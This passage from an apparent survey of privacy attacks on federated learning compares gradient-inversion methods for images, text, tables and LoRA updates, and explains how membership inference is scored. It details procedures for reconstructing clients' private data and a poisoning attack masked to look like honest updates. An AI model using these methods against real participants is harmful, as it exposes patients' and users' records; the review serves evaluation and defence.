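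To choose realistic settings, Fan and colleagues surveyed published federated systems and software libraries, particularly in healthcare. They identified eight factors: batch size, network, dataset, stage of training, initial weights, extra information, local steps and defences. They simulated 100 clients training a ResNet10 pretrained on ImageNet, and attacked it at six points between the start of training and round 10,000. The table gives the PSNR when clients sent one gradient. The medical datasets contain photographs of skin lesions (HAM10000) and microscope images of lung and colon tissue.

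| Dataset | Best earlier attack, batch of 16 | FedLeak, batch of 16 | Best earlier attack, batch of 64 | FedLeak, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.3 | 23.1 | 10.0 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet | 16.3 | 20.1 | 13.0 | 19.0 |
| Skin lesions | 14.5 | 23.4 | 11.5 | 22.2 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 11.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 16.1 |

Inverting Gradients scored only 9.4 to 10.3 dB on CIFAR-10 here, so Fan and colleagues confirm that the older attack fails in these settings, but they dispute that this makes the gradient safe. Their scoring method somewhat inflates every attack's results, because it compares each original with the most similar reconstruction in the batch. FedLeak is slower, taking about 20 minutes per attack on one graphics card, compared with 5 for Inverting Gradients.

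### Repeated labels

CIFAR-10 images were harder to recover than CIFAR-100 images of the same size. Guo and colleagues suspected that repeated labels were the cause, since 64 images from ten classes must include repeats, while their CIFAR-100 selection had none. To test this, they attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 images. The PSNR was 20.0 dB when two images shared a label, 18.4 dB when three did and 14.0 dB when all four did. They also report 22.0 dB for a batch without repeats, but all three of its scores match those for a batch of one, so one of the two entries is probably a mistake. This does not affect the decline from two images sharing a label to four.

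The proposed explanation is that images of the same class have similar gradients, so matching the batch average does little to help the search separate them. The cosine similarity between one image's gradient and the batch average was 0.74 with two images of the same class and 0.95 with four. Learning to Invert similarly declined, from 18.8 dB to 12.1 dB, while Robbing the Fed was unaffected.

Fan and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. With batches of 32 tissue images, FedLeak reached 18.8 dB when each client held a single class and 17.7 dB when each held all five. The two tests conflict less than they seem to, because a batch of 32 images from five classes already contains many images with the same label. FedLeak also has to infer the labels, which is easier when there is only one, whereas Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew them.

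### Network architecture

Guo and colleagues found that the Inverting Gradients attack worked less well on deeper networks. On CIFAR-100, it did worse against a ResNet-50 with one image than against a ResNet-18 with a batch of 64. They suggest that the attack's search is more likely to get stuck when the network is complicated, and recommend such networks as a defence.

FedLeak did better against larger ResNets. For batches of 64 tissue images, its PSNR rose from 16.1 dB on ResNet10 to 18.0 dB on ResNet34, and to 18.2 dB on a ResNet10 with layers five times as wide. It did worse on MobileNetV2, a lightweight network (15.2 dB), and on a vision transformer (14.0 dB). A larger network gives the attacker more equations but also makes the search harder, so the effect of size may depend on how well the attack searches. Fan and colleagues attacked no ResNet deeper than 34 layers, so they did not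 test FedLeak on the ResNet-50 that had resisted the older attack.

An experiment by Du and colleagues supports this explanation. GoogLeNet contains blocks that apply filters of several sizes side by side. When the attacker matched only the gradient of the first such block, which holds 2.27% of the parameters, the LPIPS was 0.088, compared with 0.205 for the full gradient. On Inception-v3, matching the gradient of any one of four blocks gave an LPIPS between 0.080 and 0.090, compared with 0.267 for the full gradient. The full gradient contains all the information in any one block's gradient, so its worse result must come from the search.

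Du and colleagues also removed skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer to a later one. Removing any one of them from ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 made reconstructions much worse, especially when the connection was near the input. Skip connections give the gradient a direct route back to the early layers, which respond most to the details of the image. But removing them as a defence would make deep networks harder to train.

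Small design choices mattered too. On a simple convolutional network, the attack's LPIPS was 0.0044. Removing the ReLU functions lowered it to 0.0011, and removing the pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area, lowered it to zero. Shrinking the filters from 3 × 3 to 1 × 1 raised it to 0.151. Du and colleagues conclude that a network leaks less when its layers discard more of the input. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that CI-Net works only on networks with sigmoid functions. Most inputs to the sigmoid lie between −2 and 2, where it is nearly a straight line and so distorts the image less than ReLU does.

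### Stage of training

Du and colleagues trained nine image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked them in every round, but the attack worked only in the early rounds. On VGG-11, an older convolutional network, the PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. Guo and colleagues likewise found that Inverting Gradients did worse on a trained ResNet-18 than on an untrained one.

FedLeak's reconstructions were also worse on trained weights, but by much less. In the first round, with batches of 32 tissue images, it reached 19.6 dB on random weights and 17.7 dB on weights trained on ImageNet. After several rounds of training, the choice of initial weights made a negligible difference. So the attack that Du and colleagues used works only early in training, but this isn't true of all attacks. Fan and colleagues also tested FedLeak on two of the nine networks, starting from pre-trained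 weights. For batches of 32 tissue images, it reached 18.2 dB on ResNet-18 and 17.4 dB on DenseNet-121. Training can even help a malicious server, since Fishing worked better on trained models, perhaps because it relies on the model's ability to tell features apart.

The papers explain the decline differently. Du and colleagues made 10,000 tiny changes to an image and measured how much its gradient moved. The gradient became more erratic as training progressed, which would make the search harder. Fan and colleagues argue instead that a trained model responds less to new data, so the attacker can't easily see how changing the image affects the gradient. Guo and colleagues found that the gradients of different images were more alike on a trained model. Both patterns could occur together, since gradients could vary erratically under tiny changes to one image while those of different images still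 lie close together overall.

### Number of local updates

Under FedAvg, the server sees the total of several steps. The one-weight model shows how this misleads an attacker. The weight is 2, the label 1 and the private input 0.8, so the first gradient is 0.48. With a learning rate of 0.1, the client moves the weight to 1.952, where the gradient is 0.449. The server divides the total change by the learning rate and gets 0.929, the sum of the two gradients.

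- A server that treats 0.929 as a single gradient calculates an input of 0.976.
- A server that knows there were two steps, and halves the total, gets 0.793.
- A server that simulates both steps can recover 0.8 exactly.

Du and colleagues prove a version of the first case for a fully connected network with two classes. Each step after the first adds a term that pushes the reconstruction away from the true input. The table shows LPIPS from their experiment, in which a client trained repeatedly on the same four CIFAR-10 images or eight CIFAR-100 images.

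| Attack and data | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, CIFAR-10 | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.252 |
| Generator, CIFAR-10 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.161 | 0.198 |
| Pixels, CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.227 |
| Generator, CIFAR-100 | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.151 | 0.185 |

The generator attack starts out worse and ends up better, probably because it can only produce plausible images, even when the gradient is misleading.

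The extra steps may protect the client less if the server knows the training settings. Guo and colleagues tested this with Inverting Gradients on CIFAR-100. After five epochs with batches of 16, the LPIPS was 0.328 if the server treated the update as one gradient, 0.170 if it simulated the training with the wrong settings, and 0.114 if it used the right ones. With the right settings, five epochs were no harder to attack than one, which gave 0.132. They nevertheless call even the best results unsatisfactory and conclude that FedAvg itself resists these attacks.

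Du and colleagues found almost no benefit from knowing the batch size. When a client trained on ten CIFAR-10 batches in turn, the pixel attack's LPIPS was 0.143 if the server knew the batch size and 0.145 if it did not. They also say a server usually doesn't know the client's training settings. Fan and colleagues assume it does, which seems more realistic, because in the usual form of FL the server tells clients how to train.

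Fan and colleagues gave each client 200 tissue images and batches of 16, so one epoch took about 12 steps. FedLeak's PSNR fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 15.6 after four and 13.6 after twelve, while the best earlier attack fell from 11.3 to 10.4. Three volunteers judged that 20.4% of FedLeak's reconstructions from the twelve-step setting showed the same content as the originals, compared with 0.35% of the earlier attack's.

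These clients used a learning rate of 0.0001, which makes the attacker's task easier. If the model hardly moves between steps, the update is close to the gradient of one large batch. In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 0.0001 would let a server that halves the total recover 0.79999. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the larger number of images. They saw a similar effect with secure aggregation, where FedLeak became much weaker when the sum covered two clients and failed when it covered three (576 images).

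### A fully connected first layer

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi avoid the search. Their attack, described earlier, recovers images that are the only ones to activate some neuron, subtracts their contributions from the gradient, and repeats. They tested it on a two-layer fully connected network with 1,000 ReLU neurons and random weights, using the gradient from one round of FedSGD. The table shows the share of images that an honest-but-curious server recovered exactly.

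| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi summarise this as 94–100% recovery on image benchmarks at batch sizes up to 128, but that is true only of ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Recovery drops sharply between batch sizes of 128 and 256 because each recovery has to expose another image for the attack to continue. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes and then stopped, for a total of 61. It found the most unusual images first, such as very dark photographs, because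 these activate neurons that few others do. An average over the batch would hide that clients with such images are most at risk.

A malicious server can keep the process going by adjusting the neurons' biases so that enough neurons respond to only a few images. Using one batch of similar images to guide the adjustment, such a server recovered 99.9% of CIFAR-10 batches of 256 images.

High resolution does not protect the client when the model's first layer is fully connected. Such a layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 weights for every pixel value, so each extra pixel value adds 1,000 equations. By Du and colleagues' parameter count, the layer could determine batches of up to about 1,000 images at any resolution. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights across the whole image, so a larger image adds unknowns but no equations.

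Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe the network as honestly trained, but they tested their attack only on random initial weights. They used 64-bit numbers, while clients usually send numbers with 32 bits or fewer, and rounding errors at that precision could interfere with the attack's repeated subtraction. They leave FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work.

### Do the results conflict?

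All four studies include an honest-but-curious server, but they cover different cases:

| Study | Networks | What the client sends | Result for an honest-but-curious server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Mainly ResNets, untrained and trained | One gradient, or the change after up to 5 epochs | Good only for single small images |
| Du and colleagues | Convolutional classifiers | One gradient, or the change after up to 10 steps | Good for small batches early in training |
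| Fan and colleagues | Convolutional classifiers and a transformer, mostly with pre-trained weights | One gradient, or the change after up to 12 steps | 19 dB for batches of 64 ImageNet photographs, and 13.6 dB for tissue images after 12 steps |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Two fully connected layers with random weights | One gradient | Exact recovery of most images, up to a batch size that depends on the dataset |

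The results of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi are consistent with the measurements on convolutional networks but undermine some of the advice drawn from them. Guo and colleagues advise clients to avoid the sigmoid, prefer complicated networks, use large batches and several local steps, and check the model for tampering. Yet if a client sends one gradient computed on 128 photographs with an untampered, fully connected ReLU network, an attacker can reconstruct nearly all the images, despite the large batch and the absence of a sigmoid. Large batches and tampering checks are therefore not enough without a suitable architecture or more local steps.

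For convolutional networks and a single gradient, Du et al. and Guo et al. treat large batches and trained weights as strong protection, but FedLeak overcame both. The older results still hold for the attacks tested, but they don't show that the gradient hides the images.

The studies agree that reconstructions get worse when clients take several local steps, but disagree about when they become harmless. After twelve steps, FedLeak's reconstructions reach 13.6 dB, well below the 18 dB that Du and colleagues require to count an image as leaked, and their average LPIPS of 0.345 is far above the cut-off of 0.1. Du and colleagues would therefore count the attack as a failure, although volunteers recognised the content of one image in five. Fan and colleagues call the same result a medium risk. None of these studies tested FedLeak on clients that train for several epochs, where a server would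 have to reconstruct images from the combined effect of many more steps.

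## Do the results carry over to text, tables and fine-tuned models?

An image attack can get every pixel slightly wrong and still expose the picture. Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2 and 30,000 for BERT. There are no intermediate values between tokens, so adjusting a guess in small steps works poorly. But an attacker can test every token in the vocabulary, and a match recovers the token exactly. Tables mix numbers with categories, and a wrong value is hard to spot by eye.

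### From adjusting guesses to testing tokens

The first text attacks adapted the image method. A language model turns each token into an embedding, so the attacker adjusts dummy embeddings until their gradient matches the client's, then looks up the nearest tokens. TAG (2021) added the absolute differences between gradients to the squared distance and gave more weight to layers near the input. Such attacks recover many words but often lose their order, because an embedding depends much more on the token than on its position. LAMP (2022) alternates the embedding search with a step that reorders the tokens, using a second language model to favour natural sentences.

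*DAGER* (2024), by Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, replaced the search with a test of whether each candidate token was in the client's text. Each column of the gradient matrix for a linear layer's weights is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the client's text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of these, the third number equals the first plus the second. A candidate token with the embedding (1, 1, 0) breaks this rule, so it was not in the text. If the text had a third token whose embedding was not a weighted sum of the first two, weighted sums could produce any three numbers, and every candidate would pass. The test therefore works only when the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers, which is 768 for the basic GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B.

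In its first stage, the attack tests every vocabulary token against the gradient of the first attention layer, the part of the network that relates words to one another. In its second, it builds sentences from the tokens that pass and tests them against the second layer. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the attacker can extend a sentence one token at a time and drop it as soon as it fails. In one batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first stage cut the candidates for the opening token from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second cut them to exactly 32. BERT reads the whole sentence at once, so the attacker must test complete sentences and stops after testing 10 million.

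The table shows results from Petrov and colleagues on CoLA, a collection of sentences that are typically 5 to 9 words long. Each cell gives two percentages, ROUGE-1 for single words and then ROUGE-2 for pairs of neighbouring words.

| Attack | GPT-2, batch of 1 | GPT-2, batch of 8 | BERT, batch of 1 | BERT, batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | 7.0 / 0.5 | 5.3 / 0.4 | 78.9 / 10.3 | 45.9 / 3.9 |
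| LAMP | 73.3 / 43.3 | 8.9 / 1.9 | 89.6 / 51.9 | 52.9 / 13.1 |
| DAGER | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 67.8 / 48.8 |

DAGER recovers far less text once a batch exceeds the limit on the number of tokens. On film reviews of 14 to 27 words, its ROUGE-1 against GPT-2 was 98.0 for batches of 32, 2.8 for 64 and zero for 128. The larger LLaMA-2 leaked more, with a ROUGE-1 of 99.7 even for batches of 128.

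Local training protected the client's text much less than it protects images. After a client trained GPT-2 on 16 reviews for 10 epochs in batches of 4 (40 steps), DAGER still scored 95.4. The embeddings hardly change during local training, so the total change in the first layer is still a weighted sum of nearly the same inputs. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the score to 84.2.

Other researchers have kept the same attacker, a server that sees one client's gradient. Gao, Xie and colleagues search over tokens directly instead of embeddings in *Gradient Inversion Attack in Federated Learning*, and *TIGER* (2026) minimises a distance to the subspace of embeddings. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) instead studies extracting training text from the shared model.

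### The error in the attack code

Some published results overstated the leakage. In *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, an undated paper from the University of Toronto, Wang and Li examined the code behind LAMP and earlier attacks. The code switched the model to evaluation mode before computing the gradient that the client was supposed to have sent. Evaluation mode turns off dropout, which sets a random share of values inside the network, typically 10%, to zero during training. A real client trains with dropout on, and the server does not know which values became zero. They found the same mistake in every implementation they checked, including those for images, where the mode also changes how batch normalisation works.

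The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores for LAMP on BERT, rerun after one or two lines of code were corrected. The scores are from runs in which the server kept its own copy of the model in evaluation mode, which usually gave the attack a better result.

| Data | Dropout off, as in the published code | 10% dropout | 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 90.0 / 44.4 | 80.0 / 11.1 | 50.0 / 14.3 |
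| SST-2 (film reviews) | 73.7 / 10.9 | 33.3 / 0 | 30.2 / 0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 65.4 / 8.0 | 47.1 / 0 | 43.1 / 4.1 |
| SQuAD (questions with a passage) | 79.1 / 3.9 | 65.4 / 4.7 | 39.7 / 1.6 |

Wang and Li's evidence is too thin to support their conclusion that federated fine-tuning of language models resists reconstruction and that clients have no immediate need for a dedicated defence. The CoLA scores match a single example, "the problem is easy to solve the question", and count the markers at the start and end of the text as words. Without the markers, LAMP recovered seven of the eight words before the correction and six after it. Word order suffered more, as the only pair that survived was the opening marker followed by "the".

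*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with dropout. It presents GRAB, an attack that guesses which values dropout removed and improves that guess along with the text. The client in the tests used dropout and did not train its embedding table, so the server received no gradient for it. On 64 CoLA sentences attacked one at a time, LAMP still had a ROUGE-1 of 75.9 and GRAB reached 87.7. For batches of 32, GRAB scored 54.9, and 53.8 when the attacker did not know the labels or sentence lengths. On RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, guessing the dropout pattern raised ROUGE-1 from 7.1 to 74.1. Dropout therefore defeats some attacks, but an attacker who allows for it recovers most of the words in a short sentence.

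Dropout could also disrupt DAGER's test when the model applies it to embeddings, because an embedding with some values set to zero no longer matches any vocabulary entry. Many newer models, including LLaMA, use no dropout by default, but a client may turn it on for fine-tuning.

Wang and Li also found that LAMP failed when the client sent its change in weights, even after one step on one sentence. Under plain gradient descent, that change is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so a server that knows the rate can recover the gradient. The failure must come from the search, unless the client used an optimiser such as Adam, whose first step keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry. ROUGE-1 can also overstate what an attack recovers. One output shared no word with the original, "julie felt hot", but scored 44.4 because both texts had the same markers.

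### Recovering sentences from other clients

All these attacks assume a server that can read one client's update. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary participant on the other clients. A client can subtract its own contribution from the average, as in the earlier example of two hospitals. The remainder mixes the text of all the other clients and usually contains too many tokens for DAGER's test. The attack then takes four steps.

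1. List the tokens that occur. As in the keyboard example, the gradient for the input tokens reveals them, provided the model keeps a separate table for output tokens.
2. Build candidate sentences token by token. The output table's gradient for a token reflects the contexts in which it came next, so the attacker prefers tokens that fit the sentence so far.
3. Compute each candidate's own gradient and check that it is present in the mixture at a consistent strength for at least three of its tokens.
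4. Subtract the confirmed sentences and start again.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use the same kind of repeated subtraction on images. In the main text experiment, four other clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 768-dimensional embeddings, on 32 film-review sentences cut to 16 tokens. The total was 2,048 tokens, 2.7 times the limit for DAGER's test. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly on the first pass and 49 more on later passes.

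The paper's highest figure for totals of up to four times the limit is 80.2%. Antipov (2026) rounded this to 80% in the headline of a Russian trade-press report, *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам* ("80% of other people's texts read without access to the originals"). The conditions are narrower than the headline suggests, and Antipov adds that the result does not give every participant automatic access to everyone's documents.

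- **Local training.** The paper calls its method FedAvg, but in most tests each client sends one gradient, which is FedSGD. Recovery did not change across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. This is surprising, because the attack's equations assume that every gradient comes from the shared model.
- **Size.** With 512 sentences of 8 tokens, recovery was 41% to 43%, and it approached zero as the total grew further.
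- **Defences.** Every tested level of added noise reduced exact recovery to zero, as did FedAdam, in which the server applies Adam to the average. The derivation also assumes no dropout.
- **Type of model.** The full attack needs a model whose attention and feed-forward parts work side by side, as in Pythia. On GPT-2, where they work in sequence, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all tests, of which 38 were right.

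Shrikanth and colleagues advertise 100% precision, meaning that every accepted sentence is correct. Precision was lower on GPT-2 and on longer emails, where it fell to 80% at 64 tokens and 67% at 96.

They also report that earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly, even below the token limit. For DAGER, this is partly due to the scoring. When a model learns to predict the next token, the last token of a sentence is only ever a target, so DAGER does not recover it, and a sentence complete except for that token counts as a failure. Petrov and colleagues' ROUGE scores for DAGER on the same task were over 99%. The new attack also led on partial-credit scores in almost every setting, so it is probably an advance, but a smaller one than the exact-match results imply.

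### Certifying the rows of a table

An attacker who reconstructs a table needs a way to tell right rows from wrong ones. Vero and colleagues (2023) repeated an optimisation attack 10 to 30 times and trusted the quarter of the values on which the runs agreed most. Diana and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computing, leaves gaps and offers no guarantee. Other attacks can check their results only if the batch has fewer records than each record has features. Photographs have thousands of features, so they easily meet this condition, but a table with ten columns would limit the batch to nine records.

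Their own attack, VGIA (April 2026), uses a malicious server that sets cutoffs and subtracts neighbouring gradients, as in *Robbing the Fed*, but it uses the model's own first layer and does not need to know how the data vary. Each subtraction leaves a weighted sum of the records between two cutoffs. In the next round, the server randomly changes the later weights, adds cutoffs inside each range that contains records, and compares the sums.

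Suppose a slice holds one record, (2, 1). If its weight is 0.5 in one round and 0.3 in the next, the weighted records are (1, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.3). The second is a multiple of the first, so the slice contains a single record. Suppose the slice also holds (0, 3), with weights of 0.1 and 0.2. The sums become (1, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.9), which are not multiples of each other, so the server splits the slice further. Once it has isolated a record, the server gets the weight from the bias gradients and divides by it to recover the record's values. It can then work out the target value, such as a person's income.

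Diana and colleagues tested VGIA on a client with 2,048 records from ACS Income, a dataset drawn from US census surveys. VGIA recovered all of them in 11 rounds and certified them in the twelfth. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even with a favourable setting that a real attacker could not know. After four rounds it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. On a set of house sales, the earlier attack with a poorly chosen setting never recovered more than 1,000 correct records and returned about 420 false ones.

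The certificate assumes that the client computes one gradient over the same records in every round, which is more realistic for a hospital than for a phone, and that the client accepts the model without checking it. Even then, rounding can cause an occasional error. The proof also assumes that no record in a slice is a combination of the others. Two identical rows break that assumption, and the server would count them as one.

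Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also certify each recovered record after only one round, and their tests include tabular data. Tabular data therefore has no natural protection when the model's first layer is fully connected, as is common for such data.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Organisations that adapt a large model together often share only a small part of it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

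W = W₀ + A × B

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The client trains and sends only these, so an attacker has far fewer equations.

DAGER's test still works on the gradient of LoRA's A matrix, but its token limit falls from the embedding size to the rank. Petrov and colleagues attacked LLaMA-3.1 8B with rank 256 and batches of four film reviews, and reached ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores of about 95%. They trained the model for three epochs first, because the B matrix normally starts at zero, which makes the gradient of A zero too. With rank 32, which Wang and Li used, the test would handle at most about 31 tokens, or one or two reviews. In Wang and Li's tests, LAMP recovered almost nothing from LoRA updates, but it did equally badly when the client sent its full change in weights, so those tests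 do not show that LoRA protects the text.

Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit for images when they compared families of attacks. They recovered low-resolution images from models fine-tuned with LoRA, but not ImageNet photographs. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (November 2026) presents new gradient inversion attacks on vision transformers fine-tuned with LoRA. A benchmark should report the LoRA rank and how much fine-tuning came before the attack, since either can determine the result.

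### Medical images

In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) showed that existing attacks were impractical when clients updated their batch-normalisation statistics during training, as hospitals normally would, and built an attack that worked in that case. FedLeak, described earlier, later reconstructed skin-lesion photographs from batches of 64.

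Similarity scores are especially hard to interpret for medical images. Chest X-rays of different people look much alike, so an attacker who submits a typical X-ray would score fairly well. An evaluator should compare the attack with that baseline and also ask a radiologist whether the reconstruction shows the patient's condition.

### Who has a shared benchmark?

Benchmarks like *FEDLAD* exist only for images. Papers on text attacks instead tend to use the same baselines, datasets and metric. Feng and colleagues and Petrov and colleagues, for example, both compare their attacks with TAG and LAMP on CoLA, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, and both report ROUGE. But Feng and colleagues exclude the start and end markers from the score, while Wang and Li include them. Petrov and colleagues' software gives one-word sentences a ROUGE-2 of zero, so perfect reconstructions of SST-2 scored as low as 86.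 Scores from different papers can therefore differ even when the attacks perform equally well.

Tables, medical images and LoRA have been studied only in separate papers, each with its own data, models and definition of success. Tables would be the easiest to standardise, because evaluators can count the rows an attack recovers exactly. They would also need to count the false rows that an attacker cannot tell from true ones, as Diana and colleagues do.

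## How are membership inference attacks scored, and what have tests in federated learning found?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a client trained on it, whereas gradient inversion reconstructs records the attacker has never seen. The attack gives each record a score, and the evaluator knows which records are members, so nobody has to judge the quality of a reconstructed image. The results are still easy to misread because they depend on which errors the evaluator counts and how many of the tested records are members.

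### Why a model gives its training data away

Models usually fit the records they trained on better than other records. A classifier's loss on a record is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. If p is 0.99 for a scan in the training data and 0.60 for a scan outside it, the losses are 0.01 and 0.51. The simplest attack labels a record a member of the training data if its loss is below a threshold.

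A record can have a low loss because it is easy to predict, even if the model never trained on it. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, accounts for this by training many "shadow models" on similar data, some with the record and some without it. Suppose the target model's loss on the record is 0.01. If the shadow models trained without the record also reach 0.01, the low loss is no evidence of membership. If they typically reach 0.5, it is strong evidence. The attacker needs enough similar data to train all these models.

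Federated learning gives the attacker more information. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the attacker of a centrally trained model is usually a customer who sees its outputs after training. In federated learning, the server and the other clients see the model's internals and a new version every round, so they can track how the loss on a record falls over time.

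Without secure aggregation, the server also sees each client's update separately, so it can run a different test that compares the update with a candidate record's gradient at the same model. For example, if a client averages the gradients of two records, (1, 0) and (0, 1), it sends (0.5, 0.5). A candidate gradient of (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that update, while a candidate gradient of (1, −1) has a similarity of 0. Members tend to score higher, but so do non-members that closely resemble a member.

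### Accuracy, AUC and TPR at low FPR

The attacker picks a threshold and flags records with scores above it as members. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags.

Accuracy is the share of members and non-members that an attack classifies correctly. In a test with equal numbers of each, random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy does not distinguish between an attack that flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members and one that flags 10% of members and no non-members, since both score 55%. A flag from the first attack is weak evidence of membership, but everyone the second attack flags was in the data, so it is a much greater threat to those people.

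AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.1, the member scores higher in three of the four member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC covers every threshold, including ones that wrongly flag a third or half of the non-members and so are useless to an attacker who needs to be sure.

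The true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR) counts only an attack's most confident predictions. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the attack flags, for example, at most 1% of non-members, then reports the share of members it still finds. Random guessing would find 1% of members. Evaluators differ on what counts as low. Microsoft's *Membership Inference Competition* ranked entries by TPR at 10% FPR, while some recent papers use 0.1%.

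### Base rates

Even a low FPR does not mean that most accusations are right. That depends on precision, the share of flagged records that really are members:

precision = (m × TPR) / (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR)

where m is the share of members among the records the attacker checks. An attack with 10% TPR at 1% FPR, run on 10,000 records, gives:

| Members among the 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
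|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 99 | 9% |

Benchmarks often use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. An attacker who checks a whole town against a clinic's model is closer to the second row, and most of the people this attack named would not be patients. To reach 91% precision in that case, the attack would need the same TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. An evaluator would need at least 10,000 non-members to measure that rate, because with fewer, a single false positive would put the measured FPR above 0.01%.

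Accuracy is a misleading score for membership inference when members are rare. If 1 record in 100 is a member, an attack that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but identifies no members. The same problem arises for rare diagnoses in a reconstructed table.

### Seven attacks, two rankings

The choice between AUC and TPR affects which attack looks strongest. In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with ten clients for 100 rounds and ran seven attacks that use the changes from round to round.

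| Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| SeqMIA | 0.89 | 10.6% |
| FedMIA-II | 0.82 | 12.4% |
| FTA-L | 0.80 | 2.2% |
| Avg-Cosine | 0.78 | 6.4% |
| FedMIA-I | 0.72 | 4.9% |
| FTA-C | 0.71 | 2.2% |
| Loss-Series | 0.65 | 10.5% |

Loss-Series has the lowest AUC but confidently identifies almost as many members as SeqMIA. FTA-L has the third-highest AUC and the lowest TPR. Small gaps in TPR mean little because SeqMIA's TPR varied by 4.5 points across the five runs, but the gap between Loss-Series and FTA-L is large.

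The difference between AUC and TPR at a low FPR matters most when judging defences. In one test, two of the ten clients trained with DP-SGD, which limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise. The AUC of Loss-Series fell to 0.54, which looks like near-complete protection, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR was 15.6%, higher than without the defence. When all ten clients used DP-SGD, FedMIA-II had an AUC of 0.53 but SeqMIA reached 0.98, so testing only FedMIA-II would have missed the leak.

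Bai and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of non-member: records that no client holds, and records that other clients hold. Without a defence, the second kind is harder to tell from the target client's own records, because the shared model has trained on both. If only the target client defends itself, the order reverses, and its records look like data from outside the system but stand out from the other clients' data. A benchmark that draws all its non-members from outside the system would miss this reversal.

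Clients were much more vulnerable when the classes were split unevenly across them. FedMIA-II's TPR rose from 12.6% with an even split to 76.0% with the most uneven one.

### Attackers who tamper with training

*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a passive attack, in which a client only observes, with attacks in which the client interferes. One of ten clients is malicious and tries to determine whether each of 300 records belongs to one of the others. The passive attack counts a record as a member if the shared model classifies it correctly. The paper also introduces its own attack, FedPoisonMIA.

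1. The attacker gives the 300 records wrong labels and computes the gradient.
2. It adds the gradient of some correctly labelled records as a mask. It chooses the mask so that the result differs from the honest updates by no more than the honest updates differ from one another, measured by the angle between them.
3. It sends this update, which pushes the shared model towards wrong answers on all 300 records.
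4. An honest client that holds one of the records, with the right label, keeps pushing the model back. The records that the model still classifies correctly are therefore probably members.

The table shows attack accuracy when the server simply averages the updates. Texas100 contains hospital discharge records with 6,170 yes-or-no features. Gradient Ascent and AGREvader are earlier active attacks.

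| Attack | Texas100, even split | Texas100, uneven split | CIFAR-10, even split | CIFAR-10, uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 64.3% | 61.6% | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| Gradient Ascent | 82.6% | 78.6% | 72.7% | 61.0% |
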